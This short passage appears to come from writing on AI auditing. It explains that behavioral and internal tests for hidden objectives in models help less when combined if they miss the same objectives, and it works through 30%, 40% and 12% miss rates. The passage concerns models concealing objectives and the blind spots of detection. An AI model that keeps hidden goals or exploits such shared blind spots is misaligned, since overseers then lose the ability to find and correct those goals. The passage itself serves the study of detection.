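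Combining behavioral and internal tests helps less when they miss the same objectives. Suppose behavioral tests miss 30% of hidden objectives and internal tests miss 40%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 12%. If the internal tests also miss every objective that the behavioral tests miss, the two together still miss 30%. Estimating the overlap would require a representative set of known objectives, which researchers have only for models they trained themselves.
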